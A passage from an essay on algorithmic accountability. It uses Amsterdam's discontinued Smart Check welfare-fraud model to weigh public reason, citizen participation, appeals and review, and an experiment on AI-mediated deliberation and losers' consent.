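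The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this outcome an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people support the same decision for different reasons. Such agreements let a city act without settling what justice requires. In Amsterdam, though, people agreed only to stop using the algorithm. The city went back to caseworkers, whose bias against women and Dutch nationals it had measured. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called stopping "a bit like no decision" for this reason. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, agreed that the old process discriminated and said the council had always held that view. Her group wanted both caseworkers and software to treat applicants with less suspicion, but the city only stopped using the software.

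The model's record is still relevant to the argument about standpoints. The recipients distrusted the model before the city had tested it, and the experts who approved it turned out to be too optimistic. But it took auditors to discover that reweighting had made things worse for parents. And the recipients' main objection was moral, so its strength didn't depend on whether the model worked.

### Public reason or more participation

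Groot Wassink's remark about justification comes close to the standard Reuben Binns proposed in "Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason" (2018). Binns points out that an algorithm's operator and the people it scores may hold different values and different standards of evidence. An explanation of how the score works doesn't help someone who rejects the standards behind it. Binns therefore thinks operators should have to justify their systems by principles that all reasonable people could accept, even if those people disagree about religion or how to live.

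Public reason would rule out some arguments. A city could not defend extra checks on migrants by saying that the Netherlands belongs to the Dutch. Nor could SafeRent have answered Mary Louis by citing only its secret formula, because nobody can accept or reject a reason they haven't seen. But both sides in Amsterdam already had acceptable reasons. Reasonable people want to protect public money and spare people from debt, and they also want to avoid treating applicants as suspects. Public reason allows all of these aims but provides no way to weigh them against each other.

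Green and others want more public participation. Green argues that letting the public choose a fairness measure is too narrow, and that the public should also help decide how to reform a policy and whether to use an algorithm at all. Johannes Himmelreich opposes such broad participation in "Against 'Democratizing AI'" (2023). He doubts that AI as such needs special democratic approval and thinks much of the proposed participation would duplicate existing government. Participation also takes time and money, which some people have more of than others, and participants can overlook moral problems. He doesn't think participation is the right response to the injustices that lead people to demand it, and would instead make the ordinary work of government agencies more democratic.

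Amsterdam provides evidence for both of them. Existing democratic government failed at first, because city council members heard about Smart Check only in the month the pilot was due to begin. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green Party member, said the council was "being informed" rather than asked to vote. Participation didn't make up for this, since recipients could improve the design but not refuse it. Himmelreich's remedy of better control over the administration seems more promising here, because a city council vote in 2022, informed by the recipients' letter, would have put the question of principle to people whom voters could remove. His case is weaker for private firms like SafeRent, whose formula no public body approves.

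### What a procedure can supply

People who will never agree about injustice can still want a fair procedure for making the decision. At a minimum, the body in charge should publish its reasons and update them as evidence comes in. Amsterdam published its reasons better than most governments, disclosing several versions of its Smart Check model and letting journalists test it on real outcomes. But it has not kept them up to date. The city's Algorithm Register entry, last changed in September 2025, marks Smart Check as out of use but still claims that the model judges applications better than staff do and treats groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. The pilot contradicted the first claim and cast serious doubt on the second.

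Recording dissent is easier than resolving it, and the record helps whoever reviews the decision later. openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, written for city employees, presents Smart Check as an example of participation and credits the Participation Council with "valuable input". It mentions that the city discontinued the algorithm but not that the recipients had asked it to. An employee who relied on the guidelines would correctly learn that consultation improved the model but would miss the recipients' larger objection.

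The city has since replaced the Participation Council. The executive proposed abolishing it on December 12, 2023, about two weeks after Smart Check ended, and the city council agreed in January. The municipality explained in its published decision (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024) that an evaluation had found the arrangement wasn't working properly. Nothing in the decision connects this with the algorithm. For the following year, no formal rules governed the city's consultations with organizations that represent recipients.

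Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) sets the rules for the new body. It has six to twelve members, appointed by the city executive, and can advise on any part of welfare policy without being asked. The executive must expressly weigh advice that arrives on time, normally within six weeks of a request, and may ignore late advice. Former members of the Participation Council can't join, which the city says is to give others a turn. City staff support the members and write up their advice according to their wishes, which should help people who have little time or experience with policy papers. But members may find it harder to tell the executive to stop when it appoints them and its employees draft their advice.

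The new body also can't take up individual cases, which go through complaints, objections and appeals. Appeals matter a lot to people like Mary Louis, who had 17 years of paid rent as evidence and nobody to show it to. But they are better at correcting a mistake about one person than at testing whether a whole scheme is justified. For example, an applicant could have proved that Smart Check had the wrong number of addresses for her, but would have had trouble arguing on appeal that the number shouldn't matter. Appeals may not build much trust, either. In the welfare study that the Max Planck Society describes, a hypothetical right of appeal raised people's trust in AI only slightly, and recipients still basically rejected AI.

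Appeals also leave the rule in place, so somebody should have to review it. Smart Check had a trial period with criteria for success, and the city stopped when the model failed them. The city deserves credit for this, since many governments have run such systems for years without testing them. But it hasn't reviewed its caseworkers' decisions as carefully. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process and had postponed it several times by 2025. City council members have also asked in a motion how the city prevents bias in handling applications, and a letter from Gemeente Amsterdam describes what it has done so far.

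Political scientists use the term losers' consent for the willingness of people who lose a vote to accept the result as legitimate. This willingness depends heavily on whether they think the process was fair. Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested whether software could increase it. They recruited 181 people online and gave them policy proposals about the minimum wage, the use of race and gender in hiring, and hiring foreign workers. An AI system interviewed participants aloud for 45 minutes about their lives and views. Another program used the interviews to predict how strongly each person would support a proposal, and displayed everyone on a chart. People who used the chart could listen to recordings of others explaining the experiences behind their views, and had to explore three quite different profiles before seeing the decision.

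The researchers randomly assigned people to receive the interview, the chart, both or neither. Everyone faced decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who used the chart rated the decisions as more legitimate, trusted the process more and saw their opponents as more rational. They did not consistently become more curious about their opponents or more willing to engage with them, and hearing other views sometimes made the divisions more obvious.

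Something similar might have helped in Amsterdam, where de Koning put the recipients' objections down to emotion and van der Vliet's group stopped taking part. But the experiment measured whether people felt a decision was legitimate, not whether it was. A chart that makes people more willing to accept a fair decision could also make them more willing to accept an unfair one, and a city might want to use it for that reason. The participants also had little to lose, since the minimum wage they disagreed about was hypothetical. The effect could be much smaller on people with more at stake, such as those whose welfare payments stop during an investigation.
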